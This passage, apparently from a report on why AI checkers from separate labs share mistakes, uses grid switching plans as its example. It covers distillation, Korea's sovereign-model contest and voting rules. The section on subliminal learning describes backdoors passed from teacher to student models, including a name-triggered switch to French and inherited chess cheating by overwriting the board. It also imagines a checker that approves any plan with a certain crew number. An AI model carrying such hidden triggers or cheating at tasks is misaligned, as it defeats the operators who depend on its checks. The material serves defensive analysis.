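| Tests | Give the job to people who wrote neither the requirements nor the training examples, and have them start from real incidents. |
| Graders | Slip in answers that inspection or calculation has shown to be wrong, and count how many each grader accepts. |
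| Tools and records | Compare the instructions, search tools and databases each checker uses. In a trial, plant a false record in one source and see which checkers repeat it. |

Ghanem also proposes a ratio for measuring whether a checker shares the blind spots of the system it checks. The ratio is the checker's miss rate on that system's own faults divided by its miss rate on faults from an unrelated source. If a checker misses 10% of the faults that engineers plant in switching plans, but 25% of those made by the AI that drafts the plans, the ratio is 2.5. It would be 1 if the checker's errors were independent of the AI's. The comparison is fair only if the planted faults are about as hard to spot as the AI's own.

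The operator also has to decide how many test plans are enough. Britain's nuclear inspectors accepted a failure rate of one in 1,000 demands for the main software-based protection system of the Sizewell B reactor. To be 99% confident of meeting such a target, engineers need about 4,600 realistic demands in a row without a failure. The same number applies to a set of checkers if a failure means that a dangerous plan gets through. If one does get through, the operator should find out why before ordering another checker, because if the fault is in the requirements, a fourth supplier will build it in too.

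## Why models from separate laboratories resemble one another

Models from separate laboratories can share causes of failure even when a customer has the requirements drafted twice and keeps the suppliers apart. The laboratories hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers, run the same tests, and buy data and computing power from some of the same companies. Some models have also learned directly from a rival's output. Some of these links can make two checkers give the same wrong answer, while others can only make them stop working at the same time.

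### Outages that coincide and mistakes that match

*The AI resilience challenge*, which Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published on 23 November 2026, centres on the difference between concentration and correlation. Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, explains that the study uses "concentration" for cases where many organisations rely on one provider, model or infrastructure, so that a single disruption hits them all. It uses "correlation" for cases where separate systems share data, architecture or decision logic and fail in similar ways, even without a supplier outage. Correlation can stay hidden until complaints, claims or lawsuits pile up at different companies, according to Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026).

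An insurer has an interest in the subject because it spreads risk over many customers and needs their losses to be largely unrelated. The researchers interviewed 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists between July and September 2026 and used the interviews to develop four risk zones. These range from limited losses that people understand to systemic ones whose causes and scale hardly anyone could determine in advance. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that the study did not measure how often systemic AI failures happen or what they cost. The study's distinction between these risks is useful, but the leaderboard records that Kim and colleagues analysed are much better evidence that separate models make the same mistakes.

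The study's example of a shared dependency is the faulty security update that disabled about 8.5 million devices in 2024. That failure had nothing to do with AI, but AI systems can also fail together through a shared dependency. Suppose two of the grid operator's checkers are each unavailable 0.5% of the time. If their outages are independent, both are down 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.0025% of the time, or about 13 minutes a year. If they share a data centre whose failures account for 0.3 of those 0.5 percentage points, both are down for about 26 hours a year.

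The operator will at least notice an outage, and can often hold the switching plans until a checker is working again. When two checkers make the same mistake, both answer promptly and agree, so their answers give the operator no sign of a problem.

### Staff, papers and benchmarks

Researchers who change employers bring their old team's methods with them, including which web pages to filter out, which settings to use and which tests to trust. Sometimes a whole group leaves together, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. If one of these methods is flawed, such as a filter that discards technical tables, both laboratories' models may lack the same knowledge. Staff moves rarely cause both laboratories' systems to go down at the same time.

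Staff moving between laboratories probably has only a modest effect on how similar their models are. Two models from one developer are built by many of the same people, often with the same code and data. Yet on the two leaderboards, their wrong answers matched only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than those of models from different developers. A few people changing companies should add less than that. This reasoning could fail if years of moves have already made all the laboratories alike, because sharing a developer would then make little difference.

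Published methods spread between laboratories faster than people do. Nearly every laboratory has adopted the transformer since Google researchers published it in 2017, and its weaknesses can lead different laboratories' models to make the same mistakes on particular kinds of plan. But publication also spreads corrections. When Michaelov and colleagues trained different architectures on identical text, the models still made very similar predictions, so shared text is a more likely cause of the resemblance than shared design.

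Choosing models by their benchmark scores can make them alike even if the laboratories never exchange anything. Suppose three laboratories are each choosing between two models. In each laboratory, one model understands an old type of switch but scores half a point lower on a popular test, which has no questions about switches. All three release the other model, so none of the released products understands the switch, and a buyer can't discover this by looking at more scores on the same test. Selecting for high scores also favours models that repeat any errors in the test's answer key.

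### Data, chips and data centres

As the discussion of training data explains, shared web text remains the most plausible source of mistakes common to many models. Laboratories also pay outside firms to recruit people who write sample answers and rate a model's attempts. If two laboratories hire the same firm, the same people may rate both models by similar instructions. If those raters prefer confident answers, both models would learn to sound sure about doubtful plans. The two assistants built on Llama 3.1 showed how strongly later training affects behavior, so sharing a data vendor could undo some of the benefit of separate base models.

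Chips affect the supply of computing power more than they affect how alike models are. Nvidia is the dominant seller of AI processors, while Google, Amazon and Huawei design their own. A processor only carries out the calculations it receives, so two models don't learn the same false rule just because they run on the same type of chip. But developers prefer architectures that run fast on the hardware they have, so a dominant chip may indirectly narrow the range of designs. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures chips for Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so a stoppage there would delay new capacity for all three, although installed chips would keep running.

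Cloud and network providers are the clearest case of shared outages without shared mistakes. In November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users. An operator that used those two websites as backups for each other could have lost both, although nothing was wrong with either model. An open-weight model on the operator's own computers would have kept working, but running it locally would not have made it any less likely to share the other models' errors.

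### How a student inherits a teacher's mistakes

Distillation makes models alike more directly than any of these links, because a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may learn only from the teacher's written answers or, if the developer has fuller access, also from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word.

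*Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) explains why this is both useful and risky. Raw records contain random errors, and a good teacher smooths many of them out, so its student can do better than a model trained on the records themselves. But the student also learns whatever the teacher gets systematically wrong. For a numerical forecast, we can write the teacher's answer to case x as

t(x) = y(x) + b(x) + e,

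where y(x) is the truth, b(x) is a systematic error and e is random error that averages zero. A student that minimises its squared distance from t(x) settles on the average answer, y(x) + b(x). If the teacher's load forecasts are 3 megawatts too high on hot days, the student's will be too. More forecasts from the same teacher only teach it the error more precisely.

Checkers can share mistakes even when their suppliers have never heard of one another. Suppose a teacher model is wrong on 4% of switching plans, and three suppliers each train a student model on its verdicts. Each student repeats 70% of the teacher's mistakes, independently of the other students, and makes mistakes of its own on 1.25% of the plans that the teacher gets right. Each student is then wrong on 0.7 × 4% + 0.0125 × 96% = 4% of plans, so its error rate doesn't distinguish it from a checker that makes unrelated errors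 at the same rate.

| | Both of two wrong | Majority of three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 0.16% | 0.47% |
| Students of one teacher | 1.98% | 3.18% |

The 70% figure is invented, but student models do inherit traits from their teachers in experiments. In *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026), students that handle both images and text took on their teacher's biases and failure modes. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared ordinary instruction-tuned models with models distilled from a reasoning teacher. On harmless prompts, the distilled models produced stereotypes 10.5% of the time, against 4.9% for the ordinary ones. But they protected private information better, leaking it 50% of the time under one kind of attack, against 97% for the ordinary models. These averages show that distillation can change behavior for better or worse, but they don't separate the teacher's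 influence from other effects of the training.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that deleting every bad answer from a teacher model's output may not stop a student model from picking up the teacher's traits. They instructed a teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those sequences began to name owls as its favourite animal, although the data never mentioned them. Researchers call this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises the result as showing that a student can inherit a trait this way as long as it shares a base model with the teacher.

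*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes the theoretical explanation for subliminal learning. If teacher and student start from the same parameters, then under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters in the teacher's direction. In a toy model with two parameters, a and b, the numbers the model writes depend on a + b and its preference for owls depends on b alone, so training on the numbers can also change the preference.

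1. Teacher and student both start with a = 0 and b = 0.
2. The developer trains the teacher to like owls, which raises its b to 2. Its number output, a + b, also becomes 2.
3. The developer trains the student only to match that output. Both parameters affect it equally, so training raises both equally, to a = 1 and b = 1.
4. The student now writes the same numbers as the teacher and has half its liking for owls.

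In a model with a different starting point, the preference for owls might depend on a parameter that doesn't affect numbers, so the same training wouldn't change that preference.

The same argument holds in general. Let Δ be the teacher's small change from the starting parameters it shares with the student, and let J be the matrix that converts small changes in parameters into changes in output. With a squared-error loss, a training step of size η moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative, so a small step can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the training data are about.

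In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) passed traits more serious than a fondness for owls from teacher models to student models. Each student shared a base model with its teacher, and the team either filtered the training data or used only number sequences.

| What the teacher did | What the student trained on | Result for the student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted letters accurately | Answers to unrelated requests | 59.8% of counts right | 27.3% before training |
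| Answered in French if a prompt contained a female name | Number sequences | French on 23.5% of such prompts | 0% with male names |
| Cheated at chess, for example by overwriting the board | Number sequences | Tried to cheat in 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |

Students trained on numbers from an unaltered teacher, or from teachers altered at random, tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games. The cheating therefore came from that particular teacher rather than from training on numbers in general. The French example is what security researchers call a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is present. A grid checker with a backdoor might approve any plan that contains a particular crew number, and the operator would miss this in testing unless one of the test plans happened to contain that number.

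Testing for the teacher's exact trait may not be enough either. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026), students sometimes developed a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's.

Early results made the amount of protection from a different base model seem more settled than it is. Dubiński and colleagues note that in Cloud's experiments the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to one of Alibaba's Qwen models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of preferences for three animals between Qwen and Ai2's OLMo in either direction. A Qwen model named cats 1.2% of the time after training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that favoured cats, compared with 2.0% before.

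Tang and colleagues searched more extensively, using many training runs on small models, and did find transfer between different models. They counted the runs in which a student preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
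| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different families, Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting point isn't necessary for transfer, but transfer through numbers is much weaker without one. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered ordinary text, which can carry more meaning than numbers. Their own results suggest that filters struggle because there may be no forbidden word or coded message to remove. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred with the same frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference. OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%, so frequencies don't explain all of the transfer.

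Two suppliers' models are most likely to share hidden traits when both suppliers fine-tune the same open-weight model on output from a related model. Using different base models lowers that risk but does not prevent models from learning explicit errors in the training text. If a teacher model's output describes a dangerous switch position as safe, any student model trained on it can learn that error, whatever its initial parameters.

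### What is known about training on rivals' outputs

Some developers disclose this training. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released several small models made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on the output of its own R1. The developers of talkie also reported using Claude. Other cases are disputed. *Residual-as-Teacher* notes that distillation was an important part of training DeepSeek's language model and that OpenAI alleges ChatGPT was used as a teacher. A competitor's allegation doesn't establish how much of the training came from ChatGPT or which mistakes came with it. A laboratory can also train on a rival's output unintentionally, by collecting web pages that the rival's model wrote.

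Companies that sell access to models commonly forbid customers from training competing models on the output. They can also look for accounts that send suspicious numbers of requests, and withhold the model's word probabilities or its full reasoning. The experiments by Dubiński and colleagues suggest that withholding probabilities would stop some transfer but not all. The letter-counting skill passed to the student through written text alone. In another experiment, the teacher had been trained to imitate a small random neural network. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next words explained 38% of the variation in that network's outputs, while one trained only on the written text explained none.

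Such measures could help a buyer who wants error diversity, because fewer models would learn from the same teacher. They also give a laboratory that copies anyway a reason to hide it, so the buyer may get less honest answers about where a model came from.

### Forces that push laboratories apart

Laboratories now keep many of their methods secret, which slows the spread of both good ideas and faults. But laboratories that don't share their methods can still make the same choices, just as Knight and Leveson's students worked alone and still made the same mistakes in geometry. Secrecy also makes it harder for a customer to find overlaps.

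Different rules for how models should behave might also make them less alike, although those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all describe broadly the same kind of assistant. US export controls limit the chips that Chinese laboratories can buy, which encourages them to use other hardware and more efficient designs. The shortage also makes distillation attractive, because learning from a strong model's answers can replace some expensive training. Export controls could therefore make models' mistakes more similar even as their architectures diverge.

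The effect that is hardest to predict comes from laboratories whose own models write most of their code. If a laboratory's model also writes the filters and tests for its successor, the successor may inherit its particular blind spots, and the models of two laboratories could become less alike with each generation. That would require the models to have started with different blind spots. In the missile experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, programs written with different coding tools often failed on exactly the same cases. Models that share such a weakness could introduce the same fault into the training software of rival companies, even if no one copied any code. On present evidence, the models seem at least as likely to become more alike as to diverge.

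### What to ask two suppliers

Zurich recommends that organisations map their dependencies beyond direct suppliers, and Netzwoche specifies that this includes the suppliers' own service providers, models and data sources. The grid operator can ask each supplier the same questions separately and compare the answers.

| Question | What a match puts at risk | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| Which base model and version did you start from? | Shared mistakes and hidden traits | The exact name and version, written into the contract |
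| Which AI systems wrote, rewrote or graded training examples? | Shared mistakes, and hidden traits if the base models are related | A list for each stage of training, with the share of examples |
| Which web archives did you use, and how did you filter them? | Shared mistakes | Sources, dates and filter rules |
| Which firms supplied human answers and ratings? | Shared mistakes | The instructions the raters followed |
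| Which tests decided which version you released? | Shared blind spots | Results for a version that you rejected |
| Did anyone who designed the data or tests also work for the other supplier? | Some shared mistakes | Work histories of the people in charge |
| Which AI systems wrote the training and filtering code? | Shared faults in that code | Review records and the tests that people wrote |
| Which cloud regions and network providers does the service need? | Shared outages | A year of outage logs with exact times |
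| Which chips does it run on, and can it run on others? | Shared outages and shortages | A demonstration on the alternative chip |
| Who can withdraw the model or any part of it? | Simultaneous loss of both checkers | Licence terms and notice periods |

If a supplier won't answer or doesn't know, the operator should assume a match until it has evidence otherwise. For the rows about mistakes, that evidence must include a joint test on the operator's own plans. For the rows about outages, the operator can compare the logs and then rehearse an outage. Cueto reports that Zurich advises companies to test whether they can override AI decisions, switch to alternatives and keep critical activities running during a disruption. The operator could cut off one shared cloud region on a quiet day, with engineers standing by, and see whether any checker still responds.

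## National and regional models as a source of difference

A sovereign model is an AI model that a state or region builds or commissions so as not to depend on foreign suppliers. The government paying for it can remove some of what its developers would otherwise share with other laboratories by opening national archives to them, hiring people who never worked for the leading companies, and insisting on text in its own language. Governments want such models mostly because a foreign supplier can cut off their access. Park (2026), in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*, reports that fear of losing access sped up Seoul's plans for systems to defend critical infrastructure. A Korean grid operator would also want to know whether a Korean model used as a checker catches mistakes that the leading foreign models make.

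### Where the weights come from

How much a national or regional model differs from others depends largely on its weights, or parameters. Developers can start from random weights and train the whole model. They can also take a foreign open-weight model and train it further on local text. Or a government can arrange for a foreign company's model to run on domestic servers. The table gives examples of each, with data measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads.

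| Method | Example | Size and data |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from random weights | Apertus, Switzerland, 2025 | Up to 70 billion parameters; 15 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages |
| | EuroLLM-9B, funded by the EU, 2024 | 9 billion parameters; 4 trillion tokens in 35 languages |
| | Mistral Large 3, France, 2025 | 675 billion parameters; data not public |
| | Solar Open 2, South Korea, 2026 | 250 billion parameters; about 12 trillion tokens, mostly English |
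| Adapted from a foreign model | SEA-LION v4, Singapore, 2025 | Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, plus Southeast Asian text |
| | Sarvam-M, India, 2025 | A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, plus Indian languages |
| Foreign model hosted at home | OpenAI for Germany, announced in 2025 | OpenAI's models on German servers |

A model described as national or regional may have been trained from scratch or adapted from a foreign model. AI Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch, then switched to adapting models from Meta and Google, and now also offers a version built on Alibaba's Qwen. An operator that used the Qwen version to check Qwen would be pairing two models with the same base. In Abu Dhabi, one institute trained the Falcon models from scratch, while a university built the first version of K2 Think on Qwen.

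Hosting a foreign model on domestic servers adds no error diversity. Adapting a model may fix some of its errors about local matters, but it probably leaves many of its other errors in place.

### South Korea's argument about starting from scratch

South Korea had to decide in public how much foreign material a national model may contain. Its Independent AI Foundation Model project, announced in June 2025, is a knockout competition. According to *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), an article in an investor newsletter, the government chose five teams from fifteen applicants. It gives them computing power and data, judges them about every six months, and moves the losers' resources to the winners. Kan and colleagues put the government's budget at about $350 million.

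The call for proposals asked for a domestic model whose makers had done everything from design to pre-training, according to Digital Today's *'From scratch' debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*. A fine-tuned foreign model did not qualify. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that the science ministry also required that no outside licence limit Korea's control and that teams follow open-source licensing rules. Kan and colleagues report that the government decided what teams could borrow only after they had submitted their models. Teams could use foreign architectures but had to train every component from fresh weights.

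One dispute concerned Solar Open, the entry from the Seoul start-up Upstage. Another company, Sionic AI, argued that Upstage had derived it from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Sionic AI cited a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the two models' layer-norm weights, lists of numbers that rescale the signals inside a network. A value of 1 means that two lists point in exactly the same direction. Upstage responded with a public session in Seoul on 2 January 2026. KoreaTechDesk reported that Upstage showed training logs and copies of the model saved at different stages.

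Sionic AI then revised its conclusion in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. Layer-norm weights are mostly positive and close in value, so even lists from unrelated models have a high cosine similarity. For example, (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.05, 0.9, 1.05) have a cosine similarity of 0.994. Subtracting each list's average gives (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.05, −0.1, 0.05), whose similarity is zero. The similarity after this subtraction is the ordinary correlation, which Sionic AI calculated for Solar Open and GLM and for two other pairs of models whose history it knew.

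| Pair | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air, from which its developers made it | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar Open and Microsoft's Phi, an unrelated model | 0.99 | 0.02 |

By this measure, Solar Open was no more similar to GLM than to an unrelated model. Sionic AI adds that layer-norm weights make up less than 0.0002% of a model with 100 billion parameters, so comparing them can't settle the matter alone.

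Naver Cloud, part of Korea's largest internet company, admitted that its entry in the country's sovereign AI project used Alibaba's encoders, separate networks that turn pictures and sound into numbers for the language model. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) cites an analysis that found 99.51% similarity. At a briefing on 15 January, Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that outside encoders were common, but that Naver had kept the weights frozen instead of training its own (transcribed in *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project*, Inven Global, 2026). Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was small. The ministry said this explanation came too late.

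The ministry disqualified Naver, although scores alone would have eliminated only NC AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026). Reviewers also criticised how Upstage and SK Telecom credited open-source work, but the ministry treated this as an ethical shortcoming and let both through, along with LG AI Research. Naver declined to try again, and the start-up Motif Technologies later took the open place.

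### What the rule didn't test

The Korean rule was about weights, but models can share mistakes without sharing weights. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) shows how much a model trained from scratch can still have in common with others. Solar Open was trained on 19.7 trillion tokens, of which 13.0 trillion were general English text and only 1.1 trillion were general Korean text. Upstage generated 4.5 trillion tokens using an older model of its own and other developers' open models. In a later stage, open models also supplied several worked solutions to each hard problem. Training on these solutions could pass on the open models' errors by distillation, even though Solar Open started from random weights.

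Upstage also used GLM-4.5-Air to select training examples. It compared the model's answers with those of Qwen and its own older model to estimate which exercises were difficult, then chose examples based on those estimates. Upstage also kept parts of the architecture close to GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. This was sensible for a team with 480 Nvidia chips and three months for the main training run, but the same limits lead other small teams to copy the same designs.

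The successor differs more in design. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), three quarters of its attention layers keep a running summary of fixed size, as in the hybrid models described earlier. Upstage carried over about 2.3% of the weights from its first model. But AI models wrote about 60% of the training text, and more than 80% of it is English. Hybrid designs are also spreading among Upstage's competitors, including Alibaba and Nvidia.

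The Korean teams share data that foreign developers mostly lack. Kan and colleagues report that in the first round, the government spent about $45 million on data, mainly books, news articles and broadcasts, and gave most of it to every team. This may help a Korean model correct a foreign one on Korean matters, but two Korean models may also repeat the same mistake from the same book. For questions about Korean grid rules, the operator should therefore try pairing a Korean model with a foreign one before trying two Korean models.

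The scoring did not measure whether a model got right what others got wrong, so it gave teams little reason to build models that fail differently. According to *Ministry of Science and ICT Reveals Reasons for Motif's Rejection* (Kim, 2026), the second round allotted 25 of 100 points to an international index of AI ability and 15 to a Korean test. Experts and users awarded the other 60. The ministry checked originality as a minimum requirement, and technical originality was one of several criteria sharing 10 points in the expert review.

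Motif designed its own architecture, training algorithm and tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). It scored 47 on the international index, ahead of Upstage at 37, SK Telecom at 35 and LG at 31, but finished last overall and was eliminated in August 2026. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company asked for the detailed scores. The ministry may have been right that users preferred the other models, but a buyer who wants a model that makes different mistakes should still test Motif's.

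### Testing a claim of independence

A buyer can turn the Korean dispute into a more useful test by checking the training as well as the weights:

1. **List the components that the job needs.** A checker that inspects photographs of switches could inherit blind spots from Alibaba's encoder. For a checker that reads only typed plans, Naver's borrowing would hardly matter.
2. **Look at the start of the training log.** An untrained model spreads its probability about evenly over its vocabulary. Solar Open's vocabulary has 196,608 tokens, so its loss should start near ln(196,608) = 12.2. If training starts from another model's weights, the loss is usually far lower from the beginning. Since a supplier could invent a log, ask for saved copies from early in training and run them on the same text.
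3. **Compare the weights with those of likely ancestors.** Subtract the averages first, and include a pair that is known to be related and a pair that isn't. Without such pairs, 0.99 looked like proof of copying.
4. **Find out which models wrote or selected the training text.** Solar Open passes the checks on weights, but its training text came partly from other developers' models.
5. **Find out what local text went in and who else has it.** Ten billion tokens of grid records that no rival has read may matter more to a grid operator than a trillion tokens of web pages.
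6. **Count joint failures on the operator's own plans.** The other checks only help choose which models to test.

Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that the legal right to modify and run a model matters more than whether its makers built it from scratch. That standard works well for security of supply but poorly for error diversity, since owning a copy of a model doesn't change its mistakes.

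### Different politics

Models from different countries answer some political questions differently. Buyl and colleagues (*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, 2024) had a range of models describe political figures and then rate how favourable each description was. Ratings differed between Western and Chinese models, but a single model's ratings also changed with the language of the request. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu found that Chinese models refused questions about Chinese politics far more often than American models did, and that the Chinese models' answers were shorter and less accurate.

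These differences are compatible with the near-identical value profiles that Huang and colleagues found, since two models can give similar advice about family quarrels but different assessments of a head of state. We can also infer very little about technical errors from the political differences, because a model that won't discuss a protest may answer questions about circuit breakers as accurately as any other.

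Some questions that sound political have a right answer. For example, which customers should lose power first is a question of values until a country writes the order into its rules. After that, a checker can get the answer wrong, and a model trained on the country's regulations is more likely to get it right. An operator should include such questions in the factual test and leave out questions of opinion.

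### Different mistakes

There is less evidence on factual and reasoning errors. The leaderboard studies described earlier compared models by developer and architecture, not by country, and the Korean ministry scored each model separately. Upstage reports that Solar Open 2 had the highest average score on Korean tests of the models the company compared. That suggests the model contains information about Korea that the others lack, but an average doesn't show whether it correctly answered the questions the others got wrong. None of these results measures how often a sovereign model and a leading one fail together.

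A study of joint failure would need at least three models: a leading foreign model, a sovereign model, and a foreign open-weight model about as accurate as the sovereign one. Without the third, researchers couldn't tell whether the sovereign model helped because of its origin or whether any second model would have done as well. They would ask all three the same questions in both the national language and English, and report results for local facts, general facts and reasoning separately.

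Suppose the leading model misses 100 of 1,000 questions. The foreign comparison model gets 30 of those right and the sovereign model gets 45. The sovereign model's apparent advantage is 15 percentage points, but with only 100 misses that difference is uncertain by roughly 13 points either way. With 4,000 questions and 400 misses, the uncertainty would halve. The researchers should also count how often two models give the same wrong answer.

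Some existing models could help show why models share mistakes. Qatar's Fanar project trained one model from random weights and adapted another from Google's Gemma 2, using the same trillion or so tokens for both. If the adapted model shares many more mistakes with Gemma 2 than the one trained from random weights does, after adjusting for accuracy, the inherited weights are the likely reason. Comparing SEA-LION v4's mistakes with those of its base model, Gemma 3, could show which ones further training removes.

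Such a study needs models that stay the same. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) compares LG's K-EXAONE with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash as simulators of Korean survey respondents. It notes that researchers can keep and rerun open weights indefinitely, while a hosted commercial model can change.

### Security of supply and the size of the gap

The strongest evidence for sovereign models concerns the supply of foreign ones. Kan and colleagues point out that the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable 5 and that other American releases came late. Open-weight models only partly solve this problem, because their developers can stop publishing new versions and some licences already require large hosting businesses to negotiate separate terms. A country that can train its own models can at least replace an old one.

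Korea still trains its national models on foreign chips. Kan and colleagues judge that the Korean chip makers Rebellions and FuriosaAI remain well behind Nvidia and AMD. An export ban could therefore stop Korea from training successors, although models already running on chips in the country could keep running.

Critics also doubt that anyone will use a weaker national model. Korea originally aimed for 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports that when the ministry announced the second-round results, Motif scored 47 and the leading models scored 61 to 63, so meeting the target would have required more than 57. A weaker model may still be useful as a second checker, since it may be right where the leader fails.

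The Korean government is pursuing two programmes. One is a competition, now in its third round, with two finalists due in February 2027. The other, for frontier models, is to start in March with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts the first programme has a future if the second succeeds, because companies and public bodies will choose the stronger model. Having a backup would still be a reason to keep both, provided that the new model doesn't start from the old one's weights or learn from its output.

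Korea's new frontier AI programme will spend most of its budget on hardware. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 Nvidia processors and 800 billion won for training data. Training data gets about 17% of the total, though it is more likely than hardware to make the model's mistakes differ from those of other models.

### Europe's computing centres

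The European Union's latest plans also focus mainly on computing power. On 13 November 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said at a meeting of EU leaders in Dublin that Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories" (large computing centres) for about €30 billion (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*). At the end of November, the EU's envoy for industrial AI proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030 (EUbusiness, *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy*).

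A computing centre adds error diversity only if someone uses it to train a different model. If companies rent the machines to run OpenAI's or Mistral's existing models, Europe gets more capacity, and perhaps safer access, but the models still make the same mistakes. Developers have already trained new models on public computers, including EuroLLM on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona. *Apertus* (2025) acknowledges a grant from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre for work on its Alps machine.

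For the gigafactories to produce different models, the EU would have to reserve machine time for training from random weights, and pay to digitise and license text that other developers don't have. The machine time could be a small part of the total. Kan and colleagues estimate that Motif spent about $15 million on computing for its latest model, including experiments. A thousandth of €30 billion would cover the computing for two such efforts, but not the staff or the data, and the resulting models might be as far behind the leaders as Motif's was. Europe should also give each team different text, rather than giving them all the same books as Korea did.

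## Choosing a set of systems and combining their answers

Suppose the grid operator has found three checkers that make different mistakes, perhaps an American model, a Korean one and an older open-weight one. It still has to combine their answers into one decision, and a bad rule can lose the benefit of their differences. The operator can use any of four basic rules, or a mixture.

| Rule | How it works | When it fails |
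|---|---|---|
| Voting | Every system answers, and the most common answer wins | Too many systems make the same mistake |
| Routing | A program called a router reads each case and sends it to one system | The router picks a system that gets the case wrong |
| Checking | One system answers and another looks for faults | The checker misses the fault |
| Abstaining | The systems answer separately, and a person decides if they disagree | All give the same wrong answer |

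### The limit on picking an answer

Voting and routing both adopt an answer that one of the systems gave. If all three checkers pass a dangerous plan, no such rule can stop it. The all-wrong rate, which is the share of cases on which every system is wrong, therefore sets a limit:

accuracy of any rule that picks a system's answer ≤ 1 − all-wrong rate.

A perfect selector, which picks a right answer whenever any system gives one, would reach this limit exactly. Its lead over the best single system is the most that any such rule can gain:

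largest possible gain = error rate of the best system − all-wrong rate.

In the example with the outdated manual, each checker is wrong on 4% of plans and all three are wrong on 1%, so the largest possible gain is 3 percentage points. A majority vote is wrong on 1.27% of plans, so it achieves 2.73 of those 3 points. This limit doesn't apply to a system that writes a new answer from several drafts, since it might combine the sound parts of wrong ones.

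Josef Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* recommends calculating this gain before building a router or a vote, which requires only one set of test cases with known answers. It also proves that the correlations between pairs of systems are not enough to calculate the all-wrong rate of three or more. The two sets of checkers below, each tested on 1,000 plans, show why.

| Number of plans | Set 1 | Set 2 |
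|---|---|---|
| Each checker is wrong | 40 | 40 |
| Each pair is wrong together | 10 | 10 |
| Exactly one checker is wrong | 90 | 60 |
| Exactly two are wrong | 0 | 30 |
| All three are wrong | 10 | 0 |

Every pair in both sets has an error correlation of 0.22, but a majority vote is wrong on 10 plans with Set 1 and on 30 with Set 2. If every mistake is a checker passing a dangerous plan, and a single objection stops a plan, Set 1 lets 10 dangerous plans through and Set 2 lets none. The operator needs to count how often all three checkers fail on the same plan before choosing a set or a rule.

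### How often 67 models were all wrong

In June 2026, Chen measured the all-wrong rate for 67 systems from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, which is an all-wrong rate of 5.2%. Chen also fitted a statistical model to the joint errors of every pair of systems, and it predicted a rate of about 2.3%. A simpler version of the statistical model predicted the rate accurately for two systems but underestimated it by more as the pool grew.

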